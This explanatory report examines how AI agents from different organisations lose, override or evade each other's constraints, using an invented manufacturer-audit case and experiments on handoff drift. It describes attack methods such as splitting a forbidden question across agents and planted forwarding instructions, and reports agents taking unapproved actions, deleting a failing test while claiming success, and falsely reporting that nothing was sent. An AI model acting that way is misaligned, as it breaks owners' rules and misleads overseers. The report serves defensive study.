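# Cross-Domain Context Bypass: How One Organisation's Rules Are Lost When Its AI Agents Hand Work to Another's

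## What is cross-domain context bypass?

Cross-domain context bypass is a security failure that can occur when AI agents from different organisations work together. An organisation gives its agent rules about which files it may open, what it may disclose and which steps need a person's approval. When that agent passes part of a job to another organisation's agent, the rules can lose their effect, even if no one has stolen a password. The other agent may never receive the rules, or it may receive them but give more weight to something else on its side. Someone may also split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and give each piece to a different agent.

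### Agents, domains and handoffs

An agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a task over many steps. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans the next step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool (for example, by opening a file or sending an email), and the model reads the outcome and plans again. Because the agent works out its steps as it goes, the people who write its rules cannot list in advance every action the rules must cover. Reid and colleagues call one result the "specification-execution gap", the difference between what a person meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it at run time.

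A domain is everything that falls under one organisation's security policy: its systems, its data and its agents. A constraint is a rule on what an agent may do or disclose in a task, such as "do not send before security review". Some constraints are enforced by software, such as a file server that blocks access to a folder however the agent phrases its request. Many others are only sentences in the text that the model reads, and they work only while they remain in that text and the model follows them. Organisations therefore add guardrails, which are filters or checks that apply a policy to an agent's inputs, outputs or actions. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a second language model that screens prompts and replies. A guardrail covers what its owner's agents send and receive, but not what a partner's agent does next.

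In a handoff, one agent passes a task to another, along with whatever text, data and credentials go with it. Handoffs within a single company can be fairly safe. In the tightly scoped customer-service and document-processing systems that Reid and colleagues describe, one agent gives the next the whole original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. A company dealing with an outside firm often cannot do this, because the full context contains information it must not share. It sends an extract instead, and its agent usually chooses what to include.

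Agents from different makers also need a common format for handoffs. In April 2025, Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that provides one. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes how an exchange works. The organisation offering an agent publishes an agent card at a fixed web address. This file describes the agent, its skills, how to reach it and how to log in. Another organisation's agent, the client, fetches the card, picks a connection method that both sides support and sends a message, which can hold text, files, links or structured data. The remote agent normally opens a task with its own ID number. The task moves through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed", and it can pause until the client supplies more information or an authorisation. The remote agent returns the result as an artifact, such as a finished report.

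The remote agent stays opaque to the client, which gets a card, a task number and a series of states but learns nothing about the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. In Ghumare's list, a task consists of an identifier, a context identifier, a state, a history and artifacts. The list includes no rule about what the receiver may do with the data, so the sender has to write one into a message or rely on an extension that both sides have adopted. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) points out that later agents may use the artifact or pass it on.

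### Where the term comes from

The term comes from *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, May 2025), a position paper that sets out a research agenda for agents from different companies that work together. It argues from plausible attacks and reports no experiments of its own.

Four of its seven challenges concern how agents behave together. Teams may form on the fly and admit members nobody has vetted. Agents may collude, which is hard to forbid without also forbidding cooperation. Each may serve its owner's interests at the expense of the common goal, and agents that retrain on one another's experience may drift towards goals that no owner chose. The other three challenges concern data. "Provenance obscurity" means that nobody can trace which input led to which action when organisations keep separate logs. Encryption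 can hide data from the agents that process it, but then nobody can vouch for what they produced. Cross-domain context bypass, which Ko and colleagues number C6, comes between these two on the list.

Ko and colleagues use the term "cross-domain context bypass" narrowly. A company rule such as "export only statistical summaries" still applies after knowledge leaves the company, but from then on no single party sees the whole dialogue. The context is split across several prompts and agents, so a guardrail that checks only one agent's exchange has too little context to detect a violation. In their example, a contractor asks each of two agents half of a forbidden payroll question. They propose a "semantic firewall" that reads the whole session.

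The measurements they suggest for C6 do not fit this definition very well, so the label covered more than its definition from the start. The measurements are the share of attack prompts a system blocks, the number of harmless prompts it blocks by mistake, and the share of agents affected when it misses an attack. But neither half of the payroll question is an attack prompt when read alone, and counting affected agents suits a different problem, in which a malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent.

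This report defines cross-domain context bypass more broadly than Ko and colleagues do, as the loss, overriding or evasion of one domain's constraints when work involves an agent in another domain. A constraint can be lost on the way, the other side can override it, or someone can evade it by splitting the request. Ko and colleagues' definition covers only the splitting. Grouping the three is useful because they all leave the organisation that wrote the rule with a violation involving a system it can neither inspect nor correct. However, they need different remedies. Repeating a rule in every message helps against forgetting but does nothing against a split question.

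### A manufacturer and an audit firm

Take an invented case. A manufacturer, A, has a supplier that maintains the machines in A's plant 7 over a remote connection. A wants an independent review of the supplier and hires an audit firm, B. A's agent asks B's agent to carry out the review, under four constraints:

1. Read only the plant 7 folder.
2. Use the data only for this audit.
3. Disclose no non-public security controls.
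4. Send nothing outside A and B before A's security review approves.

Reid and colleagues call this kind of arrangement "federated governance". A and B have agreed on common rules, by contract or through a platform, but each controls only its own agents.

A constraint may drop out when A's agent condenses the job. The agent sends B's agent a short request to review the supplier from the attached files and report any weaknesses, but leaves out the condition about A's security review. B's agent finishes its draft and emails it to the supplier for comment, having followed every instruction it received.

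Now suppose all four constraints reach B's agent intact. B's agent replies that B's audit method also requires the matching files from plants 4 and 9. A's agent has the technical permission to open those folders. It treats the reply as an instruction and sends the files, so a message from B has overridden A's rule.

Evasion depends on someone asking the right questions. For example, A's security review has approved a public summary of the audit that does not name any plant. An outsider asks B's agent which remote-access product did badly, and B's agent answers from the summary. The outsider then asks A's agent which product the supplier uses at plant 7, and A's agent answers from an old public tender. Each answer is permissible, but together they reveal a weak point in plant 7's defences that A never meant to publish.

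In the case of A and B, every login is genuine and no agent exceeds its technical permissions, unlike in an ordinary break-in, where an intruder steals a password or exploits a software flaw. The usual protections therefore have nothing to block. Version 1.0 of A2A, for example, supports cryptographic signatures on agent cards. A valid signature lets A's agent confirm that the card is B's, but it doesn't ensure that B's agent will wait for A's security review.

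Prompt injection is one cause of context bypass. It occurs when an agent reads text in a document, web page or message and wrongly treats it as an instruction. If the supplier had hidden a line in its paperwork telling auditors to forward the whole folder to an outside address, and B's agent had obeyed, A would have suffered both a prompt injection and a context bypass. But an injection can do all its damage inside one company, and a constraint can be lost without an attacker, because the sender left something out and the receiver guessed. Reid and colleagues list this second problem among the common failures of communication between agents. They add that even a shared form is not enough across organisations, since a field labelled "authorised" may mean one thing to the sender and another to the receiver.

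### How much work crosses between organisations in 2026

In the introduction to their preprint, Ko and colleagues urged the field to "pause at-scale deployment" until safeguards against all seven challenges were in place. They compared the moment to the early internet, whose builders put connectivity ahead of security, leading to decades of malware and late repairs. The preprint's conclusion is milder and asks for joint research and open benchmarks. A version has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. According to the bibliography of the survey *SoK* (2026), its title no longer includes the words "That Must be Solved".

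A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026. A month later the Linux Foundation announced, in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026), that support for the protocol had grown from more than 50 organisations to more than 150 within a year, with systems in production in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. But support can mean anything from a public endorsement to a working product, and the figure does not measure how many tasks passed from one company's agent to another's.

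Some named deployments of A2A do connect agents from different companies. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect, letting users call or message through the assistant. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending the protocol to shopping agents that deal with merchants' agents. The foundation hosts the A2A project, so it has an interest in presenting it well. A company can also use A2A in production only among its own agents. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the cloud data company Eon describes using it to connect three specialist agents within Eon's own assistant, and reports that even there the protocol did not carry the identity of the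 person asking.

Independent surveys have found few public agent cards. In July 2026 API Evangelist (2026), a publication on the interfaces through which programs exchange data, tried 22,341 web hosts belonging to providers of such interfaces. Of these, 20,185 answered, and 65 providers served an agent card, roughly three for every thousand hosts that answered. *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a paper from November, probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 cards, fewer than one per 100,000. The publishers include large industrial firms such as Siemens, as Lane (2026) reports in *Siemens Runs Its Own A2A Agent*.

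These counts can understate or overstate actual use. A client can also get a card from a registry or have it configured by hand, as Ghumare notes, so a search of the public web may miss two companies with a private arrangement. A public card shows only that an agent is on offer, not that anyone has sent it work.

Interviews support the same conclusion as the counts. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found in mid-2026 that companies rarely designed their agents to coordinate with one another, even internally. The closest real-world cases to A and B still have a person on one side. Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate, within set limits, with human representatives of its suppliers. Freight companies including DHL use agents to bargain with carriers, whose representatives are also mostly human.

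A company's agent may start dealing with other agents without the company deciding that it should. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human counterparts becomes a multi-agent system as soon as a supplier or customer starts using an agent of their own. A negotiating agent designed for human suppliers could then be exchanging work with another domain's agent, under constraints that the company wrote with a person in mind.

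## Why can two secure systems become insecure when joined?

Failures like those in the audit example are older than language models. Computer scientists found them in compilers, databases and merged company networks, and the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum described a related problem in how personal information moves through society. Their work explains how a rule can fail even when every component does what its owner set it up to do.

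### Secure interoperation

Suppose a corporation buys a research organisation. At the research organisation, Alice supervises a project and may read Bob's files, but Bob may not read hers. At the corporation, Diana is secretary to Charles, a vice president, and may read his files. After the merger, letting Charles read Alice's project papers seems natural. But if Bob also gets access to Diana's filing cabinet, he can reach Alice's papers through Diana and Charles. Gong and Qian (1993) use this case in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation* to ask what it means to join two systems safely.

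They set out two principles. The principle of autonomy requires that any access a system permitted on its own remain permitted after the systems are joined. The principle of security requires that any access a system denied on its own remain denied. New access between the systems is acceptable unless someone has explicitly forbidden it. Bob's route breaks the principle of security because his own organisation never let him read Alice's files. In *Secure Interoperation in a Multi-Domain Environment*, Shafiq, Joshi and colleagues apply the same two principles to autonomous systems that collaborate, and note that the partners may also have different policies and conflicting names for security attributes.

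In Gong and Qian's model each system is a graph. A point stands for a user together with that user's file, and an arrow from *u* to *v* means that *u* may read *v*. Access runs along chains of arrows, so *u* can reach *v* whenever a path leads from one to the other. Joining the systems adds a set *F* of arrows between them, minus a list *R* of forbidden ones. The result is secure if it contains nothing from *R* and if, for every *u* and *v* that belong to the same original system:

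*u* can reach *v* in the joined graph if and only if *u* could reach *v* in the original graph.

The "only if" half is the principle of security, and the "if" half is the principle of autonomy. The model assumes the worst about chains of access, that anyone who can read a file may pass its contents on. This assumption fits agents fairly well, because an agent can repeat in a reply whatever it has read.

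The same reasoning works for roles, if an arrow from one role to another means that whoever holds the first may use the rights of the second. Take manufacturer A and audit firm B again. A's technicians need to upload maintenance logs to B's audit workspace, so the companies agree that an A technician may act as a "contributor" at B. Inside B, the contributor role includes the "case reader" role, so that contributors can see the case they are adding to. B's case readers need A's restricted incident reports, and the companies agree that a case reader may act as an "incident reviewer" at A. The arrows now run:

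technician (A) → contributor (B) → case reader (B) → incident reviewer (A)

A technician can therefore open the restricted incident reports, even though A's own rules forbid it. Neither link alone allows this. By itself, the first link gives technicians some rights at B but no new rights at A. The second, by itself, gives B's readers rights at A, as A intended, but gives no new rights to anyone inside A.

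B's rules can be broken too. If an incident reviewer at A has all the rights of a technician, the arrows form a closed loop, and B's case readers can go through A to gain the rights of contributors at B. This lets them write to a case file they were only supposed to read.

A computer that has the whole graph can easily detect such a loop. It works out which points can reach which others in each system alone, does the same for the joined graph, and compares the results. Gong and Qian show that the work grows at most with the cube of the number of points. For a thousand roles, that is on the order of a billion elementary steps, which takes a computer seconds.

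Repairing the loop well is much harder. A and B could always delete every link, but the goal is to keep as many as is safe. Gong and Qian prove that finding the largest safe subset of *F* is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case, and none can unless P = NP. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of breaking every cycle in a graph by removing as few arrows as possible.

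Finding an answer within a fixed number of links, *K*, of the best one is as hard as finding the best one. Suppose a method could always get that close. If it were run on *K* + 1 separate copies of the network together, it would miss at most *K* links in total, so it would miss none in at least one copy and would have solved the hard problem exactly. A simpler method adds links one at a time and keeps each one that causes no violation. This is fast and always ends in a safe set, but an early choice may rule out two more useful links.

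These results hold for a deliberately simple model in which permissions never change. Gong and Qian (1996) report in the journal version, *Computational issues in secure interoperation*, that the problem is undecidable in a general setting, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in all cases. However, a fast method finds the arrangement that preserves the most access if each system ranks all its members in a single order, as military databases often do with clearance levels, and the links between systems contain no cycle.

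Checking each linked pair of systems is enough to make the whole network safe if every system links only to one central system or if the links form a tree, but not if they form a ring. Suppose A's technicians may act in a role at B, that role may act in one at the supplier, and the supplier's role may act as an incident reviewer at A. Each pair of companies finds nothing wrong with its single link, and only someone who can see all three links will notice the ring.

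Gong and Qian give this check to an administrator responsible for security across all the systems, or to a committee of the people in charge of each. A and B have no such administrator. To run the check, they would have to show each other their internal roles and permissions, which many companies would regard as confidential, and repeat the check whenever either side changed a role. When an agent finds a new partner during a task, it adds an arrow that no committee has seen.

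### The confused deputy

Even a correct list of permissions can fail to prevent misuse when one program acts for several parties. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers used a compiler kept in a directory called SYSX, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare let it write to any file in that directory. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

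Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy: a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority.

Checking the caller's identity would not have protected the bills, because the operating system correctly identified its caller as the compiler, which had a licence. If the system had applied the customer's rights instead, it would have protected the bills. But it would also have blocked access to the statistics file, which customers had no right to touch, so no single identity gives the right result for both files.

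The compiler could not easily have screened the file names either. It could not refuse names in other directories, since customers had good reasons to use them. It could not refuse everything in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory, and banning only the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler drawing some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, with no way to specify which to use.

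Tymshare first added a command that let a program "switch hats" and choose between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the rules kept growing. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

His preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and gives the holder the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. The customer would give it another for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the billing file because the customer never had one. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a modern version in which the program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file itself and passes the compiler the open file instead of the file's name.

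In the audit example, A's agent is the deputy when it sends the files for plants 4 and 9. B's agent names folders it isn't allowed to open, and A's agent opens them on A's authority. With capabilities, B's agent would have to present a reference to each folder it requested, and it would have a reference only to the folder for plant 7.

Critics of capabilities have complained that holders can pass them on without control. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) reply in *Capability Myths Demolished* that Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already has a connection to him, so a designer who wants to confine a program can withhold the connection. This does little to help A, which has deliberately connected its agent to B's.

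A capability can be taken back, contrary to another complaint. Alice gives Bob a reference to a go-between that relays his requests to the resource, and when she wants to end his access, she has the go-between stop relaying them. In the same way, A could give B's agent an address that relays requests to the plant 7 folder and close it when the audit ends, though B would keep any copies it had already made.

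Rajani, Garg and Rezk make a more damaging criticism in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They define a system as free from such attacks if, for every protected location, either the attacker cannot change what the deputy finally writes there or the attacker could have written the same thing directly. They then prove that capabilities do not guarantee this. Capabilities stop an attacker from pointing the deputy at a forbidden target, which is what the Tymshare customer did, but not from influencing what the deputy writes to a target it is allowed to use. A web server that copies a visitor's text into a protected database is open to this attack, even if the visitor cannot choose the database.

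Capabilities would suffice under certain program restrictions, but Rajani and colleagues admit that these are so strict they make the language useless for nearly all practical purposes. They propose provenance tracking instead, which labels each value with the least trusted party that has influenced it and blocks values with low labels from being written to protected places. Full tracking stops every attack that fits their definition, but it adds work while the program runs. Some influence is legitimate (a customer's program ought to affect the customer's bill), so they let the deputy's owner exempt chosen steps.

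Their proofs cover writing to protected locations, not disclosure, but an agent's outgoing message has the same weakness. A's agent is allowed to send B a description of plant 7. If a sentence from B's agent leads it to include the non-public security controls, it leaks them without opening any forbidden folder, and a capability for plant 7 would not have prevented this.

### Contextual integrity

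File permissions control who may open a file, but they cannot express A's fourth constraint, to send nothing outside A and B before A's security review approves, because it depends on circumstances as well as on readers and files. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, offers a way to describe such rules. She argues that gathering and passing on information is proper only if it suits the context and follows the norms of distribution there. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example that a patient's physical condition is a proper subject between patient and doctor, but the patient's salary is not. Sharing information once therefore does not make it free for every later use.

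Nissenbaum later made the theory more exact. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she says that a complete norm specifies five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may flow. Examples of such conditions are consent, confidentiality, a legal requirement or a judge's warrant. Her theory concerns personal information, but the parameters also fit a company's secrets.

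| Parameter | The flow A agreed to | B's agent emails its draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A's agent | B's agent |
| Recipient | B's audit team | The supplier |
| Subject | The supplier and plant 7 | The supplier and plant 7 |
| Information type | Maintenance and security records | Findings drawn from those records |
| Transmission principle | For this audit only; nothing leaves A and B before A's security review | For comment, without A's review |

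B's agent was entitled to read everything it used, but the email broke the norms under which A released the records. On Nissenbaum's account, those are the norms that apply. The email may still look proper by the norms of B's profession, since auditors commonly send a draft to the firm under audit.

Nissenbaum insists on all five parameters because a description that omits one is ambiguous. She cites two large surveys she conducted with Kirsten Martin, in which people interpreted incomplete descriptions of the same practice differently. A's agent produced an incomplete description when it condensed the job, and B's agent filled the gap with the usual practice in its own trade.

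The five parameters have a weakness that affects A's second constraint, which is to use the data only for this audit. Suppose B's agent mines the plant 7 records for a sales pitch to A. No information has moved to a new recipient, so there is no new flow to judge. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add "use" as a sixth parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Her reason is a similar case, in which one company acquires another and obtains data that it could never have received from that company directly.

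The theory also favours settled norms by default, because they usually reflect a balance worked out over time. Medicine has had centuries to settle its norms, but companies whose agents exchange work have had only a year or two. A therefore cannot rely on B's agent to know what is customary and has to state the conditions explicitly.

### What language agents change

Hardy's operating system kept its permissions apart from the text that customers typed, so no file name could rewrite them. A's agent, by contrast, gives its model one continuous text that contains A's constraints, extracts from the plant 7 folder and the latest message from B. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It predicts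 the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

He contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary form field. Programmers can prevent this by sending the field's contents to the database separately, so the database never treats them as commands. A model has no such separate channel. Developers can mark some text as data or train the model to prioritise its owner's instructions, which makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could repair its compiler, but he says the owner of a language agent can only reduce the risk and limit the harm.

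The receiver also has to interpret the rule, whereas a file server applies a permission the same way each time. If A's agent passes on its fourth constraint as "do not send before security review", B's agent may decide that B's own security review is enough. A's rule would then fail even though B's agent tried to obey it.

Language agents also make the weakness that Rajani and colleagues found in capabilities much more common. An engineer can often trace which inputs affect which outputs in an ordinary program, but every word of a language agent's reply may depend on any part of the text it has read, including B's messages. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents. Capabilities would stop B's agent from obtaining the folders for plants 4 and 9 by naming them, but they would not stop B's messages from influencing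 the wording of A's replies.

David C's main advice is to constrain the agent's actions with ordinary software that does not depend on a model's judgement. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. While A's agent was reading a message from B, it could open only the plant 7 folder, because that is all B may open. The request for the other folders would fail however persuasive it was. But the rule has to cover the agent's memory as well as its tools, because if the agent had read the plant 4 files earlier in the same session, it could still quote them.

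### Where a constraint can be enforced

A's file server checks every request for a file on A's disks. Once B's agent has a copy, it opens the file from B's disks, so no request reaches A's server. A can therefore check what leaves its systems, but after that it can check only actions that still need those systems. For anything else, A depends on B. This leaves A three ways to enforce a rule. It can filter the data before sending it, limit the authority it passes on, or get B to enforce the rule.

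Filtering suits the third constraint, which forbids disclosing non-public security controls. If A removes those details from the files, B's agent cannot leak them. However, this makes the audit less complete, because B cannot assess controls it has never seen. The filter must also recognise the sensitive passages, and it can miss a secret split across several messages.

The first constraint, to read only the plant 7 folder, mainly concerns what an agent is authorised to access. A can issue B's agent a credential that opens only that folder and expires when the audit ends, and it can hold its own agent to the same limits during the task. Neither measure depends on the rule staying in a model's context. But a credential controls only requests made to A. If A kept the files on its own systems and let B's agent query them, A could cut off the queries at any time, though B would still have a copy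 of each answer.

The remaining constraints, on use and on sending, apply mostly to what happens inside B. If B needs the full records, A cannot filter them out, and B's agent can reuse a copy or attach it to an email without A's permission. B therefore has to enforce these constraints itself, perhaps by putting machine-readable labels on the data that A's conditions cover. B's mail server could then hold every message containing audit material until A approves it. This check would work even if B's agent had lost or misinterpreted the condition, but A would still need a way to confirm that B had turned it on.

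## How do constraints weaken when one agent passes work to the next?

B's agent can lose the condition about A's security review even without an attack. When an agent condenses a job, stores a note or writes instructions for another agent, it can easily drop or soften a rule that doesn't help finish the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a typical chain. The agent in charge summarises the user's task and gives part of it to a sub-agent, which calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool can confirm that the call is genuine, but nothing connects the call to what the user authorised.

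### Constraint drift

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this kind of loss constraint drift and define it as the loss of a safety-critical constraint's "operational force" during a task that several agents share. A constraint has operational force if the agent has access to it when acting, if it stays attached to the authority the agent is using, if someone can check the action's real effect against it, and if an auditor can later reconstruct why the action went ahead. A rule can fail any of these tests even if its text is still in the original prompt.

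The paper distinguishes five modes of drift and illustrates them with coding agents:

- In memory drift, a summary or stored note omits or blurs the rule, so that "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files".
- In authority drift, a permission widens as agents delegate it, and an agent with permission to inspect a system ends up editing its live configuration.
- In information-flow drift, sensitive content enters a message, memory or tool call where it does not belong, such as a secret access key in a note to another agent.
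- In accountability drift, the log shows that an agent deleted a file but not who authorised this or on what evidence.
- In utility-induced drift, the agent gets better results by treating a rule as a cost. For example, it deletes a failing test and then reports success.

One mode can lead to another. For example, A's agent might leave out the security review when it summarises the job, which is memory drift. B's agent might then email its draft to the supplier, which is information-flow drift. Li and colleagues derive their list of modes from the points where agents pass things on, not from a count of incidents, and they do not claim it is complete. They propose keeping constraints as signed records that software checks before every critical action.

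### How a requirement becomes a remark

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured what happens to a constraint at a single handoff. Each of their tasks contains an office request, a policy, a short list of possible actions and a blocker, which is an unmet condition that forbids some of those actions. Three stages follow:

1. A reviewer reads everything and identifies the blocker.
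2. A second model call writes the handoff, which contains a text, a recommended action and some status fields.
3. An executor reads the handoff and chooses an action. It also sees the goal, any deadline pressure and the list of actions, but not the full policy or the approval records.

The permissions stay the same throughout, so if the executor behaves differently after two versions of a handoff, the handoff is the likely cause.

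Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields. A's fourth constraint, on the security review, would look like this:

| Field | What it records | A's fourth constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Whether the action must wait | Do not send the draft outside A and B |
| Prerequisite | The unmet condition | Approval by A's security review |
| Authority | Who can grant it | A's security team |
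| Fallback | What the agent may do meanwhile | Submit the draft to A and wait |

Their main example closely resembles the audit case. An agent has to send a redacted vendor summary before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review before anyone shares one externally, and the approval is missing. The reviewer marks this as a blocker, with a request for approval as the fallback. The model that writes the handoff also mentions the approval, but describes it as a formality that should not get in the way of the deadline. The executor acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

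Sun and colleagues distinguish between "semantic availability", meaning the information is still there, and "operational preservation", meaning it still restricts what the next agent may do. The words "security review" appear in both the reviewer's finding and the handoff, but only the finding makes sending depend on the approval. A company that checks only whether its rules appear in outgoing messages would miss this failure.

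The experimenters weakened the blockers with five kinds of transformation, each of which resembles something that happens in office work:

- Compression shortens the handoff, sometimes over several stages. In one case, the shortened text carried approval for one ticket over to a copy of it, because it left out that the approval was not transferable.
- Plan assimilation puts a plan or deadline ahead of the blocker, which then reads like a small change to work already under way.
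- Convergence repeats that everyone agrees or that the risk is low, until the objection disappears into an apparent consensus.
- Ownership deferral leaves the missing approval for someone downstream to sort out, without naming who has to do it.
- Precedent substitution brings in a similar earlier case, as though its approval covered the present one.

### Damaged handoffs and forbidden actions

The main experiment had 1,296 episodes on six model configurations. The reviewer had correctly identified the blocker in every episode, so failure to notice it cannot explain the later losses. Sun and colleagues count a blocker as "deactivated" if the handoff turns it into a caveat, postpones it, omits it or leaves out details the next agent needs to act on it.

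| Handoff | Episodes | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on directly (control) | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Multihop compression | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Schema-preserving compression | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

Multihop compression damaged the handoffs more than ownership deferral did, but it led to about half as many forbidden actions. One reason is that the deactivation score counts several kinds of loss, not all of which affect the executor's next choice. For example, a handoff that no longer includes who can approve an action is damaged, but the executor will still stop if the instruction to stop remains.

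A separate test by Sun and colleagues supports this explanation. They generated damaged handoffs and added back one field at a time. With no repair, executors chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of episodes. Adding only the stop label, which told executors they had to stop, reduced this to 0%. Adding only the fallback reduced it to 10.9%, and adding only the authority reduced it to 21.9%. Adding only the prerequisite, which told executors what was missing, left it at 73.4%.

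The main experiment shows a similar pattern for the fallback. In two of the conditions with several simulated stages, nearly every handoff kept the fallback, and forbidden actions stayed at or below 1.4%. In the other three conditions, between 35% and 54% of handoffs lost the fallback, and forbidden actions reached about 30%. Ownership deferral may have been especially harmful because it can misrepresent information as well as remove it. In one example, the handoff presents a note in memory as authorisation.

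A test that looks only at final actions can miss that a constraint was weakened during a handoff. When Sun and colleagues asked for a light summary, a quarter of the handoffs no longer presented the blocker as binding, yet no executor did anything forbidden.

The models also differed widely in how often they chose a forbidden action. Across all conditions, including the controls, GPT-5.4-mini never did, although 22.7% of its episodes had a deactivated blocker. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose one in 58.3% of episodes when it reasoned before answering. The study used no human judges, but a panel of five other models also rated the handoffs and was not told how each had come about. Its ratings largely matched the automatic scoring, except on whether a handoff still identified the responsible authority.

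### Repairing the handoff or checking the action

Sun and colleagues then compared two remedies on 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, running each handoff through two executor set-ups. Without a remedy, the executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs and recognised the blocker in only about 6%.

Restoring all four fields in the handoff, the first remedy, raised recognition to 99.2% and cut forbidden actions to 0%. However, the experimenters copied the correct fields from the original record and also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the permitted fallback. The result shows that executors respond well to a correct handoff, but not that an agent that has lost the rule could restore it without help.

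The other remedy was to tell the executor to check for visible authorisation before acting. This reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%, and stricter instructions or a permission lookup reduced them to 0%. But this remedy didn't change the handoffs, so 95.3% of them were still deactivated.

A softened condition matters as soon as a third agent uses the same handoff. Suppose B's agent receives a softened version of A's condition, checks for authorisation and rightly holds back its draft. It then files the handoff with the rest of the project. Later, B's reporting agent uses the file to prepare a mailing to everyone involved in the audit. If the reporting agent lacks the same check, it has only the softened text to go by, in which A's review is a formality. Sun and colleagues raise this danger but did not test it with a further agent, so the size of the effect is unknown.

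### Does this apply to two companies?

The experiment differs from the case of A and B in that all its tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of actions, and none involved a second company. Even the "multihop" handoffs came from one model, which wrote the whole sequence of imaginary stages in a single reply. Sun and colleagues repeated some conditions with separate agents in two common frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph, and found similar damage, but they ran only eight episodes for each combination.

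The experimenters also imposed the transformations. Blockers lost their force 76.7% of the time when a model wrote a handoff under the ownership deferral condition, but that figure doesn't measure how often agents defer ownership in ordinary work, which could be rare.

Finally, the experimenters told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not let caveats stop it. B's agent would have its own instructions and might be more cautious, or it might be just as trusting. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that serve different parties and can communicate only through relayed messages. Its list of 20 failure modes includes "zero verification", in which agents accept one another's assertions and denials without independently checking them.

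In this design, the executor could not look up the full policy behind the handoff. That fits a handoff between two companies better than one within a single company. B's agent normally cannot look up A's policy, but an agent inside the same company could open the original document to check.

### How often constraints disappear in ordinary delegation

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how constraints are lost when nobody deliberately removes them. Its 600 everyday tasks, in fields such as finance, healthcare and law, each combine work the agents should do with actions the user has reserved. In one, the agents check pending payments and prepare a batch, but must not pay anyone until the user approves. The payment tools are available throughout. No message contains an attack, so the only pressure to break the constraint comes from the agents' tendency to finish the job.

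Five models performed the tasks in different arrangements. Agents working alone carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and networks of equal agents did so in 0.7%. The rate was 11.7% in hierarchies, where supervisors divide the work and pass it down, and it increased with the number of supervisor levels, from 2.7% with one to 19.8% with three. The hierarchies also completed more of the tasks, 97.1% compared with 86.1% for the networks, so a company that measured only completed work would prefer the riskier arrangement.

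Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to restatement, because a worker in a hierarchy sees only what a supervisor wrote instead of the user's own words. But the deeper hierarchies also made many more tool calls, which gave them more opportunities to go wrong, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two causes.

Of the losses that Xu and colleagues could locate, 88% occurred at the first handoff. This is partly good news for A, because A's own agent writes that handoff and A can inspect it before sending it.

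In one run, a single empty message was enough to lose a user's condition. A school has asked for a fictional child's immunisation record, and the user wants a nurse to review the packet before anything is sent. The lead agent passes this condition correctly to two team supervisors, but one of them forwards an empty message to its workers. Two of those workers each reconstruct the goal from what they have, write a plan that ends with sending the record to the school, and send it. In the other team, whose worker received the condition, the worker stops at the draft and asks the user. The lead agent then incorrectly reports that nothing has been sent.

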